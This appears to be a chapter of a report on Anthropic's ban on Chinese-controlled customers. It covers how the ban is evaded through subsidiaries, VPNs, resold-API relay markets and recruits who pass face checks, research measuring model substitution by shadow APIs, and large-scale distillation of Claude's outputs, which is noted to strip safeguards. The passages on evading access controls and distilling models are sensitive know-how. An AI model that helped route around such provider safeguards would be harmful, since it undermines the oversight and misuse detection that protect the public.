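The older part of the rule limits Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, to customers who are physically in a place on the company's list of supported locations. A country's absence from the list doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic considers it hostile. When Anthropic expanded Claude.ai to 95 countries, VentureBeat noticed that Canada wasn't among them.

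A Chinese company could get around the list of supported countries by setting up a subsidiary in one of them and opening an account there. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, acknowledges that companies from China and other restricted regions had been doing this. The new rule bars organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from places where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, wherever the organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered in such places. According to The Decoder, the change took effect immediately and also applies to Russia, Iran and North Korea. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* calls it the first time a provider had pre-emptively cut off customers because of who owned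 them.

The ban isn't based on nationality. A Chinese citizen who lives in a supported country can open a personal account, and a start-up in Paris isn't banned just because its founders grew up in Shanghai.

Anthropic's main reason for the ban is that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. A Chinese parent company still controls its foreign subsidiaries, so their managers may be unable to refuse even if they want to. Anthropic also feared that these customers would build applications that end up serving the Chinese military, train their own models on Claude's answers, or compete worldwide with American and allied technology companies. The last reason is partly commercial, since Anthropic is one of the American companies that would face the competition.

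TRT World reported that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the ban would cost the company "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. It is unclear whether that was a yearly figure. Anthropic had announced $13 billion in new funding that week, so it could afford the loss. *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025) reported that the company expected to lose some business to rivals. Within hours, the Chinese developer Zhipu was offering Claude users a migration kit with 20 million free tokens, according to Tom's Hardware. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*, Anthropic also hoped that giving up this revenue would strengthen the case for export controls.

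### OpenAI and Google sell to Chinese subsidiaries

Ten months later, OpenAI and Google had not followed Anthropic's example. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 both companies confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales were legal, although the Pentagon had put all three parent companies on its 1260H list, which names firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

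OpenAI restricts access by location. It publishes a list of places where it supports its API, which includes Singapore and Taiwan but not mainland China or Hong Kong, and it may block accounts used anywhere else. It lets some Chinese-owned companies use its tools in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. The company explained that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access" (quoted in The News International, *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*). Google offers its services in both Hong Kong and Singapore, and prohibits customers from using them for distillation. It defended its sales to Chinese subsidiaries by pointing to its "strong protections" (Combs, 2026, *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries*).

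OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether a customer's owner matters if the customer behaves well. OpenAI's position has a practical advantage, because a Chinese subsidiary that can buy under its own name is easier to monitor than one that hides. OpenAI reportedly suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba after it detected possible distillation. But monitoring what a customer asks the model can't show whether its parent company later gives the resulting software to an army, which is the danger Anthropic emphasised. Anthropic's rule addresses that danger better, but to apply it Anthropic has to find out who owns each customer.

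### What each check observes

Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists a name, an email address and a phone number among the details it collects when someone opens an account. Anthropic tells customers whose card is declined to check that the billing address matches the card's country of origin and that both are on a list of supported locations. Carlini reports in *Anthropic plugs the gaps in access to Claude to stop Beijing* that the company also monitors time zones, connection methods and network settings, and asks for government identity documents from accounts it finds suspicious. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require business customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their identity and use.

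The table shows what these checks can and can't establish. It also includes a face check, which compares the photo on a document with the person presenting it.

| Check | What it observes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the connection | The network address that contacts the server | Where the user is, if the traffic passes through another country |
| Phone number | A number and its country code | Who uses the account afterwards |
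| Payment card | The card's country and billing address | Who reimburses the cardholder |
| Identity document | One person's name and nationality | Who employs that person |
| Face check | Whether a face matches the document | Who sends the later requests |
| Corporate records | Where a company is registered and sometimes who its direct shareholders are | Who owns those shareholders |
| Behaviour of the account | Time zone, network settings, amount and timing of use | The reason for the pattern |

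None of these checks reveals who ultimately owns a company. Most apply to a person or a device. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore can have a real office, a local phone number, a company card and a director with a Singaporean passport, so it could pass every check in the table without anyone forging a document.

Corporate records come closest to showing who owns a customer. They might list a holding company as the owner, but an Anthropic employee would then have to look up the holding company's owners, possibly in a country that doesn't publish them. One company can also control another through a contract while owning few or none of its shares. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how the company investigates ownership or control. It can ask customers to declare their owners, but it then has to decide whether to believe the declarations.

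### A customer with two holding companies above it

Even complete records may not settle the matter, because people can calculate indirect ownership in more than one way. Suppose a parent company in Shenzhen owns 80 per cent of a holding company in Luxembourg. The Luxembourg company owns 80 per cent of a second holding company, in Singapore, which owns 75 per cent of a software firm in London. The London firm applies for an account.

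One method multiplies the percentages. This gives the parent 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 48 per cent of the London firm, which is below the threshold. This is roughly the share of the firm's profits that would reach Shenzhen if every company paid out all it earned.

The other method traces control link by link. With 80 per cent of the votes, the parent controls the Luxembourg company. It can therefore decide how that company votes in the Singapore company, and through the Singapore company it controls 75 per cent of the votes in the London firm. By this method, the London firm is clearly Chinese-controlled.

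Multiplying the stakes can also give a higher figure than tracing control. Suppose the parent owns 45 per cent of the London firm directly, and 40 per cent of a Luxembourg company that owns another 20 per cent of the firm. Multiplying gives 45 + (0.40 × 20) = 53 per cent. But the parent doesn't control the Luxembourg company, so if the other shareholders are independent, it controls only 45 per cent of the votes in the London firm.

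| Structure | Percentages multiplied | Control traced |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of one company, which owns 80% of a second, which owns 75% of the customer | 48%, below the threshold | 75%, above it |
| 45% held directly, plus 40% of a company that owns 20% of the customer | 53%, above the threshold | 45%, below it |

Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify a method. The choice probably makes no difference in the first case, because the broader ban on organisations under Chinese control would apply whatever the percentage. The second case is harder because the parent holds more than half of the economic interest but the other owners can outvote it, and the wording supports either answer. The rule is also slightly unclear when two unrelated Chinese companies each own 30 per cent of a firm. Together they own more than half, which seems to bar the firm, although neither controls it.

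Owners also change. The London firm might pass a careful check in January and be under new ownership by March.

### Ant and ByteDance

On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that several Chinese companies, including the financial technology company Ant, were using Claude despite the ban. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, people familiar with the matter said that Ant had given employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity. Five employees of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, said it had started reimbursing engineers that year for personal subscriptions, which they used through virtual private networks (VPNs) that make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. ByteDance did not provide access itself. Other companies had foreign subsidiaries buy access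 through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

Ant and ByteDance expose different weaknesses in the ban's enforcement. Ant's accounts belonged to a company in Singapore, so Anthropic had to find out who owned that company. ByteDance's engineers subscribed as individuals, so a search of corporate records would have found nothing, and Anthropic had to work out where the engineers were located.

These practices broke neither American nor Chinese law but breached Anthropic's terms, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). Enforcement was therefore left mainly to Anthropic. The accusations came from unnamed people, and neither OODA Loop's summary nor The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* includes a reply from Ant or ByteDance. Anthropic responded that it was the only frontier AI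 company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies outside China, and that it worked with partners to find and ban accounts that broke its rules.

By then Anthropic had stepped up its detection. It was going after transfer stations, resellers that pass requests from China through accounts held abroad, and checking signs such as the time zone of a user's computer. The Insider reports that it had already used Claude Code, its programming tool, to look for users in China this way. A time zone is only weak evidence of where somebody works, and it doesn't show who owns their employer. Combined with an unusual connection and a mismatched payment card, it may still be enough to justify asking for a document.

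According to a Reuters report that Carlini cites, Alibaba barred its employees from using Claude Code at work because it believed the software could identify users linked to China. Alibaba was protecting itself, and Anthropic may not have planned this effect of its detection, but the order kept Chinese engineers away from Claude much as a more successful ban would have.

### When a cloud company makes the sale

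Businesses can also buy Claude from the large cloud providers. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* advertises Claude as available on all the major platforms, including Microsoft's. These customers open an account with the cloud provider, pay it and give it their company details. Most of the evidence in the table above therefore reaches the cloud provider first, and it is unclear how much of it Anthropic receives.

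In the cases the Financial Times described, Singapore companies bought API access through Azure, and employees in mainland China then used it over their company's internal network. To Microsoft, each buyer could look like an ordinary business customer in Singapore. US law did not forbid the sales, so to stop them Microsoft would have had to apply Anthropic's private rule, investigate each buyer's owners, and perhaps turn the buyer away.

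A cloud provider may be as good as Anthropic at identifying who owns a customer, especially if it has sold the same group office software for ten years. But it also earns money from the sale and may value its other business with the customer more than Anthropic's rule. Anthropic can require checks in its contract with Microsoft, but it would have to audit them to know whether they happened. It had a similar problem with its data-labelling vendors in the Mythos Preview breach.

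### People with no ill intent

Chinese social media users frequently report that Anthropic suspended their accounts without warning, according to WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*. Many of these users are presumably in China, so suspending them is consistent with Anthropic's ban, even if their use was harmless. The posts aren't enough to determine how many suspensions were mistakes.

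These signals are likely to misidentify some permitted users, though. A Chinese student in Germany is allowed to use Claude, but the billing check could reject her Chinese bank card. A German engineer who works from Shanghai for a week may look like a local user. OpenAI warns travellers that they may have trouble logging in from an unsupported country, and that the error can persist after they return home. If clearing the browser's stored data doesn't help, they have to contact support.

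Residents of excluded places have no such remedy. In *API geo blocked in particular countries?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user in Hong Kong complained that OpenAI had imposed the block itself, without any involvement from the Hong Kong or Chinese government. Researchers lose access too. WIRED spoke to Chinese academics and engineers who preferred Claude to domestic models for writing code. A ban meant to keep a capability from an army also keeps it from civilian researchers, such as a university biologist who needs a script to sort her data.

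A business that Anthropic wrongly flags has limited options. Under the commercial terms, Anthropic can suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the regional rules. It promises to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer and to restore the service once the customer has fixed the problem, but it accepts no liability for losses from the suspension. A customer in Singapore who disputes the decision must try to settle informally for 45 days before going to arbitration in San Francisco. A small firm would probably find it cheaper to switch to another model.

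### Whether a leaky ban is worth having

The simplest argument against the ban is that people in China still use Claude. WIRED found that Anthropic's safeguards had often failed and that sellers offered accounts on the shopping site Taobao and the messaging service Telegram. Chinese users began posting their impressions of Fable 5 as soon as Anthropic released it. The ban may not have stopped distillation either, since Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of running a large distillation campaign through thousands of fake accounts, which Alibaba denied. On this view, the ban mostly excludes people who follow the rules, as Meta's licence did after LLaMA leaked.

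Supporters of the ban can reply that an incomplete ban can still be useful if it makes access more expensive, riskier or slower. The evidence that the ban slows access is poor, at least for individuals, who had Fable 5 almost immediately. An excluded user may have to pay for a VPN or a borrowed account, but a large company can easily afford this.

The case for added risk is more convincing. A company that depends on Claude for its daily work can lose access at any time, along with whatever it built around the model. ByteDance's arrangement is consistent with this, since it paid for subscriptions but left its engineers to hold the accounts, which is an awkward way to equip a large workforce. Alibaba's order to its staff also suggests that a big company takes the risk of detection seriously.

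The ban's effect depends on what the excluded user wants. It hardly hinders an intelligence agency that needs a few hundred good answers, because the agency can get them through a single account. Distillation takes far more requests, which gives Anthropic more chances to notice. A Chinese company that wants to sell a Claude-based product worldwide faces the greatest obstacle, because its customers and competitors can see what it is doing. The ban therefore probably protects Anthropic and its allies from commercial competition better than it keeps Claude from the Chinese military, although Anthropic put the military danger first.

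The ban would also be more effective if other companies adopted it. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, told WIRED that Chinese models were six to nine months behind American ones, so exclusion from all American models could hurt a Chinese developer considerably, while exclusion from Claude alone does much less harm. Under the rules that OpenAI and Google described in July 2026, a Singapore subsidiary that Anthropic turned away could legally buy access to a competing frontier model from either of them.

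## The market in resold API access

People in China who can't open a Claude account can buy access from a transfer station. The customer's software sends its requests to the station's server abroad, which forwards them under one of the station's own accounts and passes back the answers. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

Zilan Qian investigated this trade in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), partly through informal conversations. The customers she describes include professors, students, programmers and companies. They usually pay 1 yuan for usage officially priced at $1, a discount of about 86 per cent at seven yuan to the dollar. The cheapest sellers charge 5 to 10 per cent of the official price. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) found an offer of $3,333 in Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, a discount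 of roughly 98 per cent. These are advertised prices, and buyers who receive a weaker model or pay for extra tokens get a worse deal.

Nobody has a good count of the sellers. *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, from The Information, quotes an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* repeats another newspaper's figure of tens of thousands of resellers nationwide. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers from eight days of scanning data and later more than 80,000, but one business can run many servers.

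### A chain of specialists

Few sellers do everything themselves. At the top of the supply chain, merchants collect accounts in bulk, and others supply the phone numbers and payment cards needed to open them. In the middle, operators combine hundreds of accounts into a pool and replace those that Anthropic closes. The transfer station sells access to the pool through a Chinese-language website and provides billing and customer support. Some of its customers repackage the access and sell it to individuals on Taobao. Lenhard notes that the roles often overlap, and many operators run both a pool and a station.

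The suppliers advertise openly. The most common relay program in Team Cymru's scan is free and open-source, and its public page lists 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen of the sponsors sell access to models through relays, seven sell connections that appear to come from private homes, and two sell accounts.

This division of labour makes the market hard to shut down. A station can buy more accounts if Anthropic bans the ones it has. If a station closes, its suppliers and customers remain, and Qian estimates that somebody can set up a replacement within hours.

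Since April 2026, Anthropic's identity checks have included a live photograph for some users. Qian reports that, to get past these checks, recruiters travel to lower-income countries to find people willing to complete them in person. She points to an earlier black market in which people in Cambodia and Kenya had their irises scanned for the Worldcoin identity project, and dealers sold the scans for under $30. Someone who lends their face to a Claude account may later find it attached to a fraudulent bank account, so evading the check can harm people who never wanted to use the model.

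### Where the margin comes from

Chinese developers describe the business as "one fish, three meals", meaning that a station can profit from the same customer in three ways.

A reseller can buy access cheaply and sell it at a higher price. Its suppliers collect promotional credits, obtain company or student discounts, buy other people's unused allowances, and split flat-rate subscriptions among several users. Flat-rate plans are especially valuable because the same usage would cost far more at the API's per-token price. Some suppliers also pay for accounts with stolen cards, so the reseller gets access for almost nothing. In all these cases the customer can still get the promised model, while Anthropic or the cardholder bears the cost of the discount.

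A station can also deliver less than it sells. It might send a request for Claude Opus to a cheaper Claude model or a Chinese open-weight model and label the answer as Opus. It might also charge for more tokens than the customer used. Some of the extra charges are innocent, because providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored, and a station that keeps switching accounts loses this discount.

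The third possible source of income is selling logs of everything customers send and receive. Logs from programming tools can contain a company's code, the model's reasoning and solutions that a programmer has checked, which are all useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers have said that selling these logs is the real business and that cheap access merely attracts customers. Qian found collections of Claude outputs online with no clear source, but she could not verify that stations systematically sell their logs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* presents the resale as an established fact, which goes further than her evidence.

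Qian thinks resellers can offer the lowest prices only if they also make money by selling logs. Stolen cards could also explain these prices, but nobody knows how many accounts are paid for with them. Resellers still have an incentive to sell logs, because customers can't tell when they do.

### Seventeen services in 187 papers

Researchers buy resold access too, and their published code sometimes shows where they bought it. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used this code to find what they call shadow APIs. A shadow API sells access to official models in places the developer excludes, uses the seller's own credentials, and doesn't disclose where it sends requests. The definition leaves out aggregators that disclose their suppliers and cloud providers such as Azure.

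Zhang and colleagues began with papers accepted at two 2024 conferences, ICLR (machine learning) and ACL (language processing). Of these, 2,113 had public code, and 92 of the projects called a language model through an API. Twenty-one of the 92, or about 23 per cent, used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other projects that called the same addresses, looked for new shadow APIs in those projects, and repeated the search until they found no more. They ended up with 17 services and 187 papers, of which 116 had passed peer review.

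Only the 23 per cent figure resembles a rate, and it covers papers with public code at two conferences. The 187 papers were found by following links between projects, so they can't show what share of all research uses resellers. A reseller's address in the code also doesn't prove that the authors used that reseller for every published result.

Most of the authors worked at institutions in places such as China, where providers restrict access. Price was probably another reason to use a reseller. A laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university ran one of the 17 services and marked some of the service's models as coming from unknown sources.

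### Three services compared with official APIs

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services, which they call A, E and H, in depth between September and December 2025. They chose popular services that were open to the public and sold access to models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They tested eight models at each service and counted each model at each service as one endpoint, for a total of 24. They sent the same questions to each endpoint and to the official API, with the same settings where possible, and averaged the results of three runs.

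The questions came from a mathematics competition (AIME 2025), a graduate-level science test (GPQA), the US medical licensing examination (MedQA) and a legal reasoning test. Only three of the eight models took the medical and legal tests.

| Service | Average loss of accuracy, maths and science | Average loss of accuracy, medicine and law | Endpoints that failed the fingerprint test |
|---|---|---|---|
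| A | 9.81 points | 16.96 points | 5 of 8 |
| E | 2.64 points | 15.71 points | 2 of 8 |
| H | 6.46 points | 14.75 points | 4 of 8 |

The most striking result was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 83.82 per cent of MedQA questions correctly through Google's API and about 37 per cent through each of the three services. In the first run with service A, 619 of the 1,273 questions were answered correctly only through the official API, and 22 only through the reseller. On the legal test, the model scored 40 to 43 points lower through the services than through Google's API.

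This was by far the worst case on those two tests, and it accounts for most of the loss in the table's medicine and law column. GPT-5-mini stayed within about two points of the official API on the medical questions at all three services. Service A did badly with other models on the mathematics competition, losing 40 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost 39 with DeepSeek's reasoning model. A buyer could therefore get good results with one model and very poor results with another from the same seller.

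Zhang and colleagues also tried known jailbreaks and had another model score how harmful the answers were. For one attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers from the official API scored 0.90 and those from the three reseller services about 0.67. For an attack on GPT-5-mini, answers from service A scored 0.04 and those from the official API 0.02. A safety researcher who tested the models through these services could have underestimated the danger in the first case and overestimated it in the second, though the second difference is tiny.

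### How fingerprinting works

Accuracy shows that something is different, but not which model is answering. To investigate this, Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model from patterns in its answers. The tester asks many known models a fixed set of questions and stores the answers. Software converts each model's answers into numbers so that it can measure how far apart two models are. The tester then asks the suspect endpoint the same questions and looks for the nearest match among the stored models, of which this study had 60.

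Eleven of the 24 endpoints were nearest to a model other than the one advertised. At service H, for example, an endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini was nearest to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Another three endpoints matched the advertised model but were unusually far from it.

The team tested the tool on six of its own endpoints, three that served the advertised model and three that secretly used another. The tool wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3 per cent of the time and missed substitutions 5 per cent of the time. If those rates held in the market, the tool would raise fewer than one false alarm on average among 24 endpoints, so error alone is unlikely to explain the eleven failures.

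A match with the wrong model still doesn't prove substitution, because the tool always returns the nearest model in its collection, even if the real one isn't there. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 were nearest to GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, but neither was especially close to it. They scored only 2 to 8 points below the official API on the mathematics competition, which would be surprisingly good for such a small model. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similarly small, scored 3.33 per cent. The services may well have been using something other than GPT-5, but GLM-4-9B seems an unlikely candidate.

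Four of the eleven failures most closely resembled a newer or larger model than the one advertised. For instance, two endpoints sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash resembled Gemini 2.5 Flash. These cases don't fit the explanation that sellers save money by supplying an inferior model, although service A charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and could have profited even from supplying the newer one.

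Different settings can also change a model's answers. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed a cheaper statistical test that needs 250 requests per audit, and found that changed settings can make an endpoint fail even when it serves the right model. The test in *KBF* (2026) instead checks which obscure facts a model reliably gets right or wrong. All of these tests observe only the end of the supply chain, so a station that fails may have passed on a substitute that its own supplier sold it as the real model.

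Passing the test also doesn't show that an endpoint performs as well as the official one. All three Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints matched the right model but lost about 47 points on MedQA. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. The three services agreed with the official answers at almost identical rates, between 49.57 and 49.65 per cent, so they may have shared a supplier, though a common fault in how they handled the test requests could also have produced this pattern.

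Qian and Tom's Hardware both report that the researchers audited 17 services, but the researchers tested only three for accuracy and identity, over a few months, and state that the results don't extend to the other 14. They didn't test Claude. Most of the endpoints they tested cost about 60 to 110 per cent of the official price, so the study isn't direct evidence about stations that sell Claude for a tenth of its price.

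### Twenty relays in 2026

A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), did include Claude. It tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The researchers asked 25 questions per model, five times each, using questions that the real model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong. Nine of the 20 relays differed noticeably from the official API on at least one model. At the worst of them, the model sold as Opus 5 answered 41 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 100 per cent for Opus 5 through the official API.

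The team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, and seven changed from passing to failing or the reverse. One relay had passed with Astra in the first round. In the second, it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. It may have been sending some traffic to an older model.

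Partial substitution of this kind is hard to detect. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that used GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, instead of Astra for a quarter of its answers. Their test detected the substitution in only 4 per cent of the simulations. When the relay used Luna for half its answers, the test detected it in 78 per cent.

They also compared the number of tokens each relay reported for identical requests. For a question that OpenAI's API counted as 36 input tokens, three relays reported more than 4,400. The relays might have added hidden instructions or falsified the count. Most of the extra tokens were cheaper cached tokens. A fixed surplus of about 4,200 tokens makes up most of the count for a short question but adds only 4 per cent to a request of 100,000 tokens.

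At the six relays where the team could check the account balance, the charges matched the reported tokens to the cent. One of the six was among the relays that reported thousands of extra tokens, so its customers paid for them.

The team found no malicious code in 3,332 answers, although it asked only harmless questions. Its sample excluded relays without an English website or card payment, so it probably missed many of those that Chinese developers use.

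### Why buyers trust the sellers

A seller who breaks Anthropic's terms may still be honest with customers. The terms protect Anthropic, and the buyer wants the seller to break them. A station also depends on repeat business, so it has a reason to keep its customers reasonably happy.

Buyers share community lists that rank stations by price and uptime, and they complain publicly when a model seems "dumbed down" or a service seems "diluted". These rankings and complaints are a form of social enforcement, since a station with a bad reputation can lose business without any court or regulator being involved. Stations run customer-support groups on WeChat, and some pay people who bring in new buyers.

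Buyers can easily observe price and reliability, but ranking stations on these measures may favor dishonest sellers. A station that uses a cheaper model than it advertises can charge less and probably has fewer interruptions, so it may rise in the rankings. Zhang and colleagues compare the trade to the economist George Akerlof's market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't, so buyers won't pay extra for quality, and honest sellers struggle to compete.

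Paying more offers little protection. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy across their 24 endpoints. Wu and colleagues found problems at seven of ten cheap relays and two of ten that charged the official price or more, but chance could plausibly explain the difference in such a small sample (p = 0.07). A large discount is still a reason for suspicion, though a high price doesn't show that a relay is reliable.

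Some websites now test whether a station supplies the model it advertises, and some sellers display badges for passing. Wu and colleagues found that the sites' public descriptions lacked the data needed to judge how often the tests are wrong. A station might also recognise test requests and send only those to the real model. The tests still make cheating somewhat harder, especially if customers also run their own at unpredictable times.

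Some sellers are open about quality. Service E offered models from more than 54 suppliers and labelled some as unstable, distilled or reduced in capability. Zhang and colleagues bought only those labelled as coming from the official source, and two of the eight still failed the fingerprint test.

Reputation also matters less to a seller who may soon disappear. China requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Most stations skip this, and Qian reports that the risk of doing so grows with the size of the business, which gives stations a reason to stay small. Zhang and colleagues found 17 services, 15 of them run by individuals who didn't reveal a verifiable identity. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the paper was written. A seller with a ruined reputation can presumably start again under another name.

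### Results from an unknown model

A paper that used a shadow API may attribute its results to the wrong model. This error may not undermine a comparison of two ways of phrasing a question, but it invalidates a measurement of how safe GPT-5 is or how well Gemini answers medical questions. Other researchers may also be unable to repeat the work after the service closes.

Zhang and colleagues don't know how many of the 187 papers contain wrong results, and they withheld the titles. They have been notifying authors, and don't treat the use of a reseller as misconduct. Assuming that 30 per cent of the papers needed new experiments, they estimate a direct cost of $115,000 to $140,000, excluding later papers that relied on the results. That cost seems manageable. Finding out which papers need new experiments is harder, because testing a service now can't show what it supplied two years earlier.

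They recommend using the official API wherever possible. Authors who can't should publish the endpoint's address, the model name and the dates of use, test the endpoint before and during the experiment, and keep the raw answers. Co-authors in supported countries could run the queries through the official API, which would help a Chinese university group more than a warning not to use resellers. Researchers who don't need a frontier model can run an open-weight one on their own machines and know exactly which model it is.

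### What the developer can no longer see

Anthropic's ban moved much of this use to sellers whose customers Anthropic can't identify. Several people may share one account, and all their requests arrive from the relay's address. If Anthropic finds a dangerous request, it can close the account. But it may never learn who wrote the request, and that person can continue through another account in the pool. The pool also mixes different customers' requests, which makes it harder to recognise misuse that develops over many conversations.

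When a station forwards requests to Claude, the model still runs on servers operated by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and the safeguard classifiers can still block an answer. Qian's argument that American providers no longer control the running of the model for these users therefore goes too far in such cases. But Anthropic can no longer tell who sent a request, which matters most for safeguards that depend on who is asking. If the station secretly substitutes an open-weight model, Anthropic never sees the request, so its classifiers cannot check it.

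Advertising and network traffic also make relays visible. Relays have to advertise to find customers, and Anthropic's staff can read the same rankings as the buyers. Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading 1.4 gigabytes over eight days. It couldn't read the requests or tell what they were for, but it gave the affected AI providers the addresses of the relays it had identified.

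## Copying a model's abilities through its API

Some of the requests that reach Claude through transfer stations come from other AI developers that want its answers as training data. This practice, called distillation, lets a developer copy part of what a model can do without access to its weights. A provider can protect the weights with encryption and physical security, but it has to send out the answers because they are what it sells.

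### From one model's answers to another model's weights

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The student's developer chooses a skill, such as repairing faulty code, and collects thousands of tasks that require it. The developer sends the tasks to the teacher, saves the answers, and throws out the bad ones, for instance by running the code to see if it works. Training on the remaining answers slightly adjusts the student's weights to make each of the teacher's tokens more probable given the tokens before it. After enough examples, the student tends to handle new tasks of the same kind much as the teacher would.

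The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a small case from 2024 in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

The teacher can also grade the student's attempts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the teacher gives the scores, the student learns from the teacher's judgement without copying its wording.

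None of this requires the teacher's weights, because the student has its own and can differ from the teacher in size and design. If an answer averages 4,000 characters, 16 million answers fill only about 64 GB, roughly a thirtieth of the 2 TB model in the earlier example of weight theft. That is about 0.05 per cent of the text a large service sends out in a year, so a limit on outgoing data would not stop the copying.

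Distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, and the developer doing the distilling still needs a good deal of computing power. But the student model may gain abilities beyond what the saved answers cover. Anthropic reports from its own research that distilling a frontier model can help a student gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

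According to Anthropic, a model's safeguards don't carry over to a student model trained on its answers. The classifiers stay on Anthropic's servers. The student could in principle learn to refuse requests if the saved answers included refusals, but a developer looking for useful examples would probably delete them.

The most valuable material is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic therefore withholds the raw version, and much of its contest with the distillers has been over access to it.

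### Where a normal method becomes a breach

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Many researchers also use other companies' models and write about it openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for a report carried by The Straits Times. In one paper from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. In another, from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan trained a smaller model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating AI agents.

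OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without its permission, and Google prohibits its customers from distilling its models. Whether a customer breaks these rules depends on what it does with an answer after receiving it, which the provider can't observe from its server.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the term "illicit distillation" only for covert, unauthorised campaigns on an industrial scale. A professor who trains a small model on 5,000 answers falls outside that definition but might still breach the contract. The Straits Times notes that distillation itself isn't illegal. The legal case is clearer against the use of stolen payment cards and API keys, which Anthropic says often pay for these campaigns.

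Alongside Anthropic's complaint, Fortune (2026) noted that the company agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of downloading their books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models. This makes Anthropic look inconsistent, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

### Anthropic's accusation of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

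| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Evidence specific to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
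| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three in the West, accounts for under 1 per cent.

Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, but it did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify much of this. It also has a stake in the result, since it supports export controls on chips and argued in the same post that distillation makes them more necessary.

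The MiniMax evidence is probably the strongest. Anthropic noticed that campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. The quick switch is weak evidence by itself, because many honest customers also try a new model right away. But it is fairly convincing when combined with the narrow subject matter and the match with MiniMax's release plans.

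### Why providers have to link accounts

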